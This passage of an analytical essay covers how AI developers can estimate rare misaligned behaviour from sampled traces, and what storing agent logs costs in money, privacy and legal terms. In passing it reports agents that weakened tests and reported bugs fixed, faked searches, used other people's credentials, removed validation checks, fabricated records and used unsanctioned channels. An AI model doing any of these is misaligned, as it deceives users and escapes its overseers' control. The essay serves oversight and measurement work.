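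- A behaviour must occur at least 10 times in the sample for the audit to be sure of discovering it.
- There are at most 10 new behaviours.
- The chance of missing any behaviour above the threshold may be at most 5%.

Dividing the 5% among ten behaviours leaves 0.5% for each. The threshold is the rate at which a behaviour would occur fewer than 10 times in the sample with a probability of 0.5%:

P(fewer than 10 occurrences in 700,000 replies) = 0.05 ÷ 10 = 0.005

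For rare events, the count roughly follows a Poisson distribution, and the average count that satisfies this condition is 20. Dividing 20 by 700,000 gives 0.00286%, or one reply in 35,000. The rule of three is the same calculation for one occurrence of one behaviour, so comparing against it shows how much requiring more occurrences or including more behaviours raises the rate.

| Occurrences needed | Possible new behaviours | Average count at the threshold | Threshold |
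|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 3.0 | 0.00043% (1 in 234,000) |
| 1 | 10 | 5.3 | 0.00076% (1 in 132,000) |
| 10 | 1 | 15.7 | 0.00224% (1 in 45,000) |
| 10 | 10 | 20.0 | 0.00286% (1 in 35,000) |

Most of the increase comes from requiring ten occurrences, which seems a sensible precaution. The audit found no new misaligned behaviour in GPT-5.4's live conversations. If the assumptions hold, any such behaviour occurred in fewer than one in 35,000 replies in the traffic studied. On a service that produces 100 million replies a day, a behaviour just below that rate would still occur more than 2,800 times a day.

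The weakest assumption is that the audit always discovers a behaviour that occurs ten times or more. The only evidence for this is the retrospective check on calculator hacking, which was an easy case. OpenAI reports that calculator hacking in GPT-5.1 was the most common misaligned behaviour in the study. Even at GPT-5.2's much lower rate of 11 per 100,000, a sample of 700,000 would contain about 77 cases, nearly four times as many as for a behaviour at the threshold.

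Even slightly imperfect discovery would matter. If the audit noticed only 90% of behaviours with ten or more occurrences, it would miss any given one 10% of the time, however common the behaviour was. That is twice the error budget for all ten behaviours combined. If there were ten new behaviours, the audit would miss at least one about 65% of the time.

OpenAI could test the assumption by having one team invent behaviours and plant ten examples of each in a large sample, then counting how many of the behaviours another team's audit finds. By the rule of three, an audit that found all of 30 planted behaviours could still be missing up to 10% of such behaviours. To support a miss rate below 0.5%, the audit would have to find all of about 600 planted behaviours.

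Still, registering a threshold is much better than the usual practice of announcing that an audit found nothing, because readers can see what OpenAI claims and which assumption to dispute.

### Searching where failures are more likely

The oversampling and weighting that Williams and colleagues suggest make rarer failures easier to find. Suppose a million conversations contain 20 failures, and the company can judge only 10,000 conversations. A random sample has only an 18% chance of containing any of the failures. But suppose the company also has a *selector*, a program that costs little to run and marks 1% of conversations as suspicious, including 16 of the 20 failures. The company judges 5,000 marked conversations and 5,000 unmarked ones.

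| Group | Conversations | Failures | Judged | Failures found, on average | Weight of each |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suspicious | 10,000 | 16 | 5,000 | 8 | 2 |
| Others | 990,000 | 4 | 5,000 | 0.02 | 198 |

The company is now almost certain to find some failures. It will usually estimate about 16 per million (8 × 2), slightly below the true 20, because it nearly always misses the four in the larger group. About one time in fifty, it finds one of those four, which raises the estimate by 198. Over many samples, the estimates average 20.

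This makes failures much easier to find, but it doesn't help to rule them out. Suppose the company had found no failures in either group. By the rule of three, 5,000 clean conversations from the larger group would put the upper limit on its failure rate at 0.06%, or nearly 600 failures. A simple random sample of 10,000 clean conversations would have put the limit at 300 failures per million, about half as high, because none of the sample would have been diverted to the suspicious group.

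The company can get a much lower limit only by assuming that the selector marks most failures. If the suspicious group contained five failures, reading half of the group would miss all of them only 3% of the time, so the group probably contains at most four. If the selector marks at least 80% of failures, the whole million contains at most about five. The reduction from 600 to five depends entirely on that 80% figure, which the company can measure only on failures it already knows about.

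Pinterest's system shows that this kind of sampling is practical, although it measures users' posts and not the behaviour of AI systems. Dobi and colleagues select posts with probability proportional to views times a risk score, after adding a small constant to the score so that no post has a zero chance of selection. The score affects only the chance of selection. A language model labels the selected posts separately, and weighting corrects the estimate for the uneven selection. Pinterest has run the system daily for over a year, but it keeps the rates for sensitive policies confidential, so outsiders can't check them.

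Uneven weights reduce precision, and Pinterest tracks how much using the *effective sample size*:

(sum of the weights)² ÷ (sum of the squared weights)

In the example above, the 10,000 judged conversations have an effective sample size of about 5,100. Dobi and colleagues found in simulations that relying too heavily on the risk score made the trade-off much worse.

OpenAI has a selector called LASER, short for Logistic Augmented Sampling over Embeddings, Recursively. An *embedding* is a list of numbers that represents the meaning of a text, and a logistic classifier is a simple model that can turn that list into a probability. OpenAI says LASER combines these classifiers with reasoning models to identify "high-value data for evaluation". The name suggests a repeated process in which the reasoning models, which cost more to run, label some conversations, and the classifiers, trained on those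 labels, select which to label next. This should find more failures for the same money. To estimate a failure rate from them, OpenAI would also need to know each conversation's chance of selection, including those the classifiers ranked lowest.

### Rare replies to the same request

A failure can also be rare because a model's output is usually partly random, so the same request can get many safe replies and then a harmful one. A sample of live traffic normally contains only one of the possible replies to a given request.

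In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) sent each of 313 harmful requests to five open-weight models 10,000 times, without trying to get around the models' safeguards. When Llama-3.1-8B always chose the most likely next word, it gave harmful replies to 1.6% of the requests. Over 10,000 random attempts per request, it gave at least one harmful reply to 74.0% of them. For Olmo-3-7B, the figures were 0.3% and 17.9%.

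These results are reliable only if the judge is extremely accurate. If a judge wrongly flagged one safe reply in 10,000, about 63% of requests that only ever got safe replies would still be flagged at least once in 10,000 attempts. The low figure for Olmo suggests that the judge made false flags less often than that on Olmo's replies, but some of the 74% for Llama could still be false alarms.

Sending every request 10,000 times is too expensive for routine use, so Angell and colleagues use *importance sampling*. They build an unsafe version of the model by adding a pattern to its internal activity that makes harmful replies more likely. They then sample *k* replies from the unsafe version and correct for the change:

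estimated risk = (1 ÷ k) × sum of p(x)/q(x) over the harmful replies

Here p(x) is the probability that the original model would write reply *x*, and q(x) is the probability that the unsafe version would. Suppose the original gives a harmful reply once in 10,000 attempts and the unsafe version once in five. In 500 replies, the unsafe version produces about 100 harmful ones, whose weights, p(x)/q(x), average 0.0005. The estimate is 100 × 0.0005 ÷ 500 = 0.0001, which is the original's true rate. 500 replies from the original would have only a 5% chance of including a harmful one. Angell and colleagues report that their method matched ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer replies.

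The unsafe version must have some chance of writing every harmful reply that the original could write. Angell and colleagues can guarantee this by mixing in the original model's word probabilities. But if the added pattern encourages one kind of harm and not another, the second kind will stay rare and may not appear among the 500 replies. The estimate would then be too low, and no one could tell from the sample.

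The result also applies to only one request, and Angell and colleagues found that harmless rewording could change the risk by several orders of magnitude. A developer therefore needs estimates for many requests to predict the failure rate in live use. The researchers report that a statistical model of extreme values, fitted to such estimates, accurately predicted the average and worst-case risk for requests outside the original set. The method requires access to the AI model's internal activity, so outsiders can't use it on a closed model without the developer's help.

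Anthropic instead extrapolates from the riskiest queries in a small evaluation. It found that their risk follows a power law as the number of queries grows, and it uses this pattern to forecast the worst cases at the scale of deployment. The forecast is reasonable if the rarest failures follow the same pattern as the more common ones, but a failure with a separate cause may not.

### Failures that a selector misses

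A selector is useful only if failures have the features it selects for. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes finding problems from how users respond. Conversations in which the user's mood worsens are roughly twice as likely to contain a problem, so searching them first makes sense. But the developer in the calendar example, whose agent weakened a test and reported the bug fixed, would probably thank the agent and close the session. Successful deception will often leave users satisfied, so this selector would rank some of the most serious cases low.

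If all 20 failures in the example with a million conversations look ordinary to the selector, the chance of finding any of them falls to about 10%, compared with 18% for a random sample of the same size. The company could reduce this risk by using several unrelated selectors and continuing to read a substantial random sample.

Changing how records are selected or weighted cannot reveal a failure that requires an ability past traffic never involved, as with the payment agent mentioned earlier. The records contain zero cases of that failure, and multiplying zero by any weight still gives zero. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that oversampling would not be enough for new risks of this sort.

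To observe such failures, somebody has to create the situations that produce them. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes auditor agents that use considerable computing power to change a model's tasks and surroundings, watch its response and adapt their next attempt. The agents have found models using other people's credentials, removing validation checks that blocked their progress, and fabricating replacement records without telling the user. These findings show that the models can do these things, but they don't give a rate, because nobody knows how often live use would produce the situations that the auditors constructed.

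## Whether fuller recording is worth its cost to budgets and privacy

Companies could close many of the gaps in their records by recording more runs and reading more of what they record. Most of the expense comes from reading traces, because storing them is cheap. Privacy is a stronger objection than expense, because traces contain a lot of information about other people and can leak even if nobody ever reads them.

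### The cost of storing, judging and reviewing traces

Dynatrace, which sells monitoring software, surveyed 450 senior IT leaders at large enterprises in 2026. According to Help Net Security's *Companies are discarding the logs they need to catch a breach*, half of their organisations drop or never collect an average of 86% of their logs. A large enterprise spends an average of nearly $2.5 million a year on logging tools, and two-thirds of the organisations said the cost of their approach had outgrown its value. Dynatrace has an interest in such findings, but the survey is still reasonable evidence that large companies discard logs to save money. It is weak evidence about what they do with agent traces, because it covers logs of every kind.

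Independent cost figures for agent traces are scarce, so the costs must be estimated piece by piece. The calendar run's model calls take in 480,000 tokens, or about 2 megabytes of text. If a company has 100,000 such runs a month and pays an assumed price of 2 cents per gigabyte, storing them costs about $4 a month. In the experiment by Zhang and colleagues, judging a full trace cost about 6 cents. If the judge flags 2.8% of runs, as in the earlier example with complete traces, and a reviewer paid $60 an hour spends 15 minutes on each flag, human review would cost $42,000 a month.

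| Monthly cost for 100,000 runs | Examine every run | Examine a random 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Storing every trace | $4 | $4 |
| Judging by a model | $6,000 | $600 |
| Human review of flags | $42,000 | $4,200 |

Costs could be much higher than $4, which leaves out what a commercial log platform charges for receiving and searching data. The 6-cent judge named the wrong fault about three-quarters of the time, so a reliable one may cost more. Investigating a serious incident costs far more. The outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack used about $400,000 of computing on some 1,300 transcripts, or roughly $300 each.

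Storage can also become expensive if a company saves the repeated history in long runs. A run with 400 model calls instead of 20 would take in about 162 million tokens, and storing 100,000 such runs would cost about $1,300 a month. Storing each message only once would cut this to about $6 a month.

Checking a model's output as it is produced adds to the cost of running the model. Srikumar and Nguyen report that Anthropic's classifiers for policy violations at first added 23%. Anthropic reduced this to about 1% by running a light check on all traffic and the expensive analysis only on what looked risky. As a result, anything that passes the light check is never examined closely.

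The cost of human review is harder to reduce. Srikumar and Nguyen cite cybersecurity, where analysts face thousands of alerts a day, many of them false, and 71% of staff in security operations centres report burnout. Their doubts about logging everything seem justified for processing logs but probably not for storing them. Metz reports in *Anthropic introduces zero data retention option for firms using advanced AI* that Anthropic, which now asks some customers to store their own traces, expects the storage fees to be "immaterial".

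A tight budget is therefore a poor reason to record only a sample of runs, even if there is only enough money to examine a sample. Storing an unread trace costs almost nothing, and someone can still read it if an incident later makes it relevant.

### What a stored trace exposes

A trace can contain anything the agent opened. If the calendar agent loaded a customer's real calendar to test its fix, the trace would include any medical appointments in it.

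The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) allows a company to hold only the personal data it needs for a stated purpose, a principle called *data minimisation*, and only for as long as that purpose requires. How many traces a company may keep, and for how long, therefore depends on why it wants them. If 8,400 traces are enough to estimate how often agents weaken tests, the company would struggle to justify keeping 100,000 for that purpose. To investigate incidents, it needs every trace, because nobody knows beforehand which will matter, but perhaps only for some weeks. Keeping all traces indefinitely in case they prove useful is the hardest to defend.

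CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* overstates the law when it claims that storing proprietary data violates the GDPR, which protects information about people and doesn't cover trade secrets as such. Contracts and professional rules restrict many companies more than the GDPR does. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes firms that must notify all their customers before another supplier may hold their data, and firms with strict rules on who may see privileged legal material or drug-safety reports.

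Companies also worry about what a provider will do with the records later. OpenAI and Anthropic say they don't train on business customers' data by default. But Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia, Palantir, and others restrict advanced AI model usage over privacy concerns* reports that C Spire, a telecoms company, has contracts that let both providers collect technical usage data, and that the company finds their explanations of this data unclear.

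Security practitioners disagree about how seriously to take such worries. In Global Security Mag's *Palantir, Nvidia and Booz Allen restrict AI models over data security concerns*, John Strand of Black Hills Information Security calls the outcry over 30-day logs "kind of insane", since companies already keep records of their email and databases. Donald McFarlane of Xcape thinks a provider should have duties like those of someone looking after another person's property and keep nothing beyond the agreed purpose. The two positions are compatible if the purpose is narrow and the provider deletes the logs on time. Strand advises anyone who still objects to run an open-weight model on their own machines, which would keep their activity out of the provider's records.

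### How long OpenAI and Anthropic keep content

Under *zero data retention*, a provider processes a customer's prompts and responses without storing them afterwards. OpenAI offers this to approved customers of its API, the interface through which other software calls its models. It still keeps images that its classifier flags as possible child sexual abuse material, and if it needs to investigate severe risks, it can withdraw zero data retention from a customer for particular models.

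The table combines OpenAI's terms with those in Anthropic's *API and data retention*, both as of November 2026. The period for safety scores comes from Anthropic's *How long do you store my organization's data?*.

| Record | Kept for |
|---|---|
| OpenAI: prompts and responses in abuse-monitoring logs | Up to 30 days by default |
| Anthropic: API conversations with most models | Not kept by default |
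| Anthropic: conversations with Mythos and Fable models | 30 days |
| Anthropic: conversations that its safety systems flag | Up to 2 years |
| Anthropic: safety scores for flagged conversations | Up to 7 years |
| Anthropic: local Claude Code and Cowork sessions available through its Compliance API | 6 years by default |
| Anthropic: sessions of agents that it hosts | Until the customer deletes them |

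These retention periods create a selection effect. Under zero retention, Anthropic may keep flagged conversations for up to two years but stores none of the others. This is tail sampling in which conversations that the safety systems miss have no chance of selection. Someone studying the surviving conversations a year later could learn a good deal about the misuse that Anthropic's classifiers detect, but nothing about the misuse they miss.

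In June 2026, Anthropic stopped offering zero data retention for its Mythos and Fable models. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* explains that some attacks are visible only across many requests, as when someone sends hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden prompt, hoping one will work. By default, no employee can read the stored conversations. A few approved reviewers can open flagged ones, and a tamper-proof log records each access.

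Some customers responded by moving sensitive work elsewhere. Nvidia limited Anthropic's models to less sensitive work and used its own models for proprietary projects, according to Global Security Mag. A large US utility cancelled a planned test of Fable, according to Tom's Hardware. Demanding fuller records can therefore make the records less representative. Suppose sensitive work makes up 20% of runs and fails 3% of the time, while other work fails 1% of the time. The overall failure rate is 1.4%, but if the sensitive work moves elsewhere, the rate in the provider's records falls to 1%.

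Both companies have since tried to monitor content that their staff can't read. OpenAI announced Private Safety Processing in August, and Anthropic released a public beta of Enterprise Frontier Safeguards in November. In Anthropic's system, customers keep 30 days of prompts and responses in their own cloud storage, under their own encryption keys. Software scans the stored text for patterns and sends any alert to the customer. Metz reports that Anthropic also gets an alert but can't see the related data. OpenAI says in *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) that it too will receive only a narrow signal about the type of activity involved. OpenAI also offers a version in which the company itself stores the encrypted content.

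Anthropic has not shown that 30 days is the right retention period. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* (2026) notes that the company has argued only for storage over "a meaningful period of time" and has not disclosed how long a stretch of traffic the software analyses together. An attacker who spread an operation over a longer period might escape notice.

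### What the EU AI Act requires

The AI Act's logging duties cover only high-risk systems. They were postponed in 2026 and will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III, such as assessing people's creditworthiness, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that other EU safety laws cover. The bank's loan agent would probably be in the first group, but an ordinary coding agent would be in neither.

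Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The events must be relevant to identifying risks or substantial changes to the system, monitoring by the provider after sale, or monitoring by the organisation using it. Article 19 requires providers to keep the logs under their control for at least six months, unless other law, especially data protection law, provides otherwise. Security Boulevard's *Article 12 and the Logging Mandate* (2026), a vendor's blog post, explains that Article 26(6) sets the same minimum for organisations that use the system.

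Article 12 specifies minimum log content only for systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other biometric data. Those systems must log when each use began and ended, the database they searched, the input that produced a match, and the people who verified the result. The appliedAI Institute's *Record-keeping* notes that the Act gives no specific guidance on which data other systems should record. The Act doesn't mention prompts, tool arguments or tool outputs.

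A provider might therefore argue that metadata is enough. I doubt it would satisfy the first purpose for the loan agent, because a record that a tool ran for two seconds can't show that the agent rejected an applicant unfairly. Article 12 doesn't mention sampling. Logging only one run in ten would be hard to reconcile with recording events over the system's lifetime, but the article doesn't require anyone to examine every log. A bank that deleted all its records after 30 days would not meet the six-month minimum, so it would need some kind of second log.

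No finished technical standard fills these gaps yet. *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026) reported in June that neither of the two standards in preparation was final. The international one, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging*, was still a final draft in September. The European one, EN 18229-1, matters more legally, because companies that follow it should be presumed to comply with the Act. VDE, a German standards body, says its draft covers how to use risk management to identify which events to log, which suggests that much of that choice will stay with the company.

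### Five designs that record less or expose less

A company can choose an option between keeping everything and keeping nothing. Each of the following designs removes one source of bias and intrudes less on privacy than storing full traces permanently.

| Design | Bias it removes | Bias it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Full recording of a small random share of runs | Selection by outcome | Runs outside the draw, such as those on machines without logging |
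| Everything for a short time, with a hold after an incident | Loss of runs that looked unimportant at first | Too many failures that people notice quickly |
| Metadata for every run, content for some | An unknown mix of runs in the content sample | Failures that look normal in metadata, unless the content sample is random |
| Automated summaries in place of text | Absence of customers who refuse to have their text stored | Errors by the model that writes the summaries |
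| Sealed storage open to outside auditors | The developer's choice of what outsiders see | Activity that nobody recorded, and customers who refuse access |

Recording a small random share of runs is the best design for estimating rates, but it helps little after an incident. If ten agents take part in an attack and the company records 1% of runs, there is a 90% chance that it recorded none of the ten.

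Short retention with a hold works better for incidents. When one occurs, the company suspends deletion of the related traces. But somebody has to notice the incident in time. If a customer misses a meeting three weeks after the calendar agent's faulty fix, the company has nine days to find the trace before a 30-day limit deletes it. OpenAI's agents had been using unsanctioned message boards in training since May, so a 30-day limit would have deleted the earliest records before the attack in July. A company should also hold a random sample of ordinary runs from the same period. Otherwise, investigators will have nothing to compare the runs that went wrong with.

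A company that keeps metadata for every run can count its runs of each kind, which it needs to do to weight a content sample correctly, but metadata can't replace the content. Metadata also carries privacy risks, because session times linked to a named employee are personal data and a list of connected applications can reveal what a company is working on.

With automated summaries, a model reads each trace and stores a short description or a label before the company deletes the text. Anthropic's alerts, which it calls Safety Cases, work somewhat like this and contain neither prompts nor responses, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (2026). But once the text is deleted, nobody can go back and check it with a new question in mind. A summary written before anyone had noticed calculator hacking might have read "searched the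 web and answered", recording a sham search as a real one. Somebody who tampered with a trace could also mislead the model that summarises it. Keeping the full text for a random 1% of runs would let the company measure the summariser's errors and look for new kinds of misbehaviour.

Sealed storage keeps the full text but restricts who can read it. The new systems from OpenAI and Anthropic do this in part. Their customers decide who may read the content, so an outside auditor would need permission from each one, and those with the most to hide might refuse. Customer control also makes it harder for the providers to estimate rates. Anthropic can count its alerts, but it can't tell how many were false unless customers report what they found. Customers could tell the provider whether each alert was real or false, and give verdicts on a random sample of sessions that raised none, without sharing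 any text.

An auditor also needs to know that nobody has removed or altered traces. The company could send the auditor a hash of each trace when the run ends. The auditor couldn't read the trace from the hash, but could later draw 100 hashes at random, ask for the matching traces, and see whether any had changed or disappeared. The auditor would still need an independent count of runs to detect any that the company never recorded.

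A company can combine several of these designs. Suppose it keeps metadata on every run for six months, the content of every run for 30 days, and the content of a random 1% for six months. With 100,000 runs a month, a thief who copied the store would get the content of about 105,000 runs, compared with 600,000 if the company kept everything for six months. The random sample would contain 6,000 full traces. If a reliable judge found no weakened test in any of them, the 95% upper limit on the share of runs with a weakened test would be 0.05%. At the prices assumed earlier, judging each month's 1,000 sampled traces and reviewing the flags would cost about $500.

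The main loss is the content of runs whose failures are discovered after 30 days, which seems acceptable for most coding agents. But a rejected loan applicant may take months to complain, so the bank should keep the content of its loan runs longer and accept the greater exposure.
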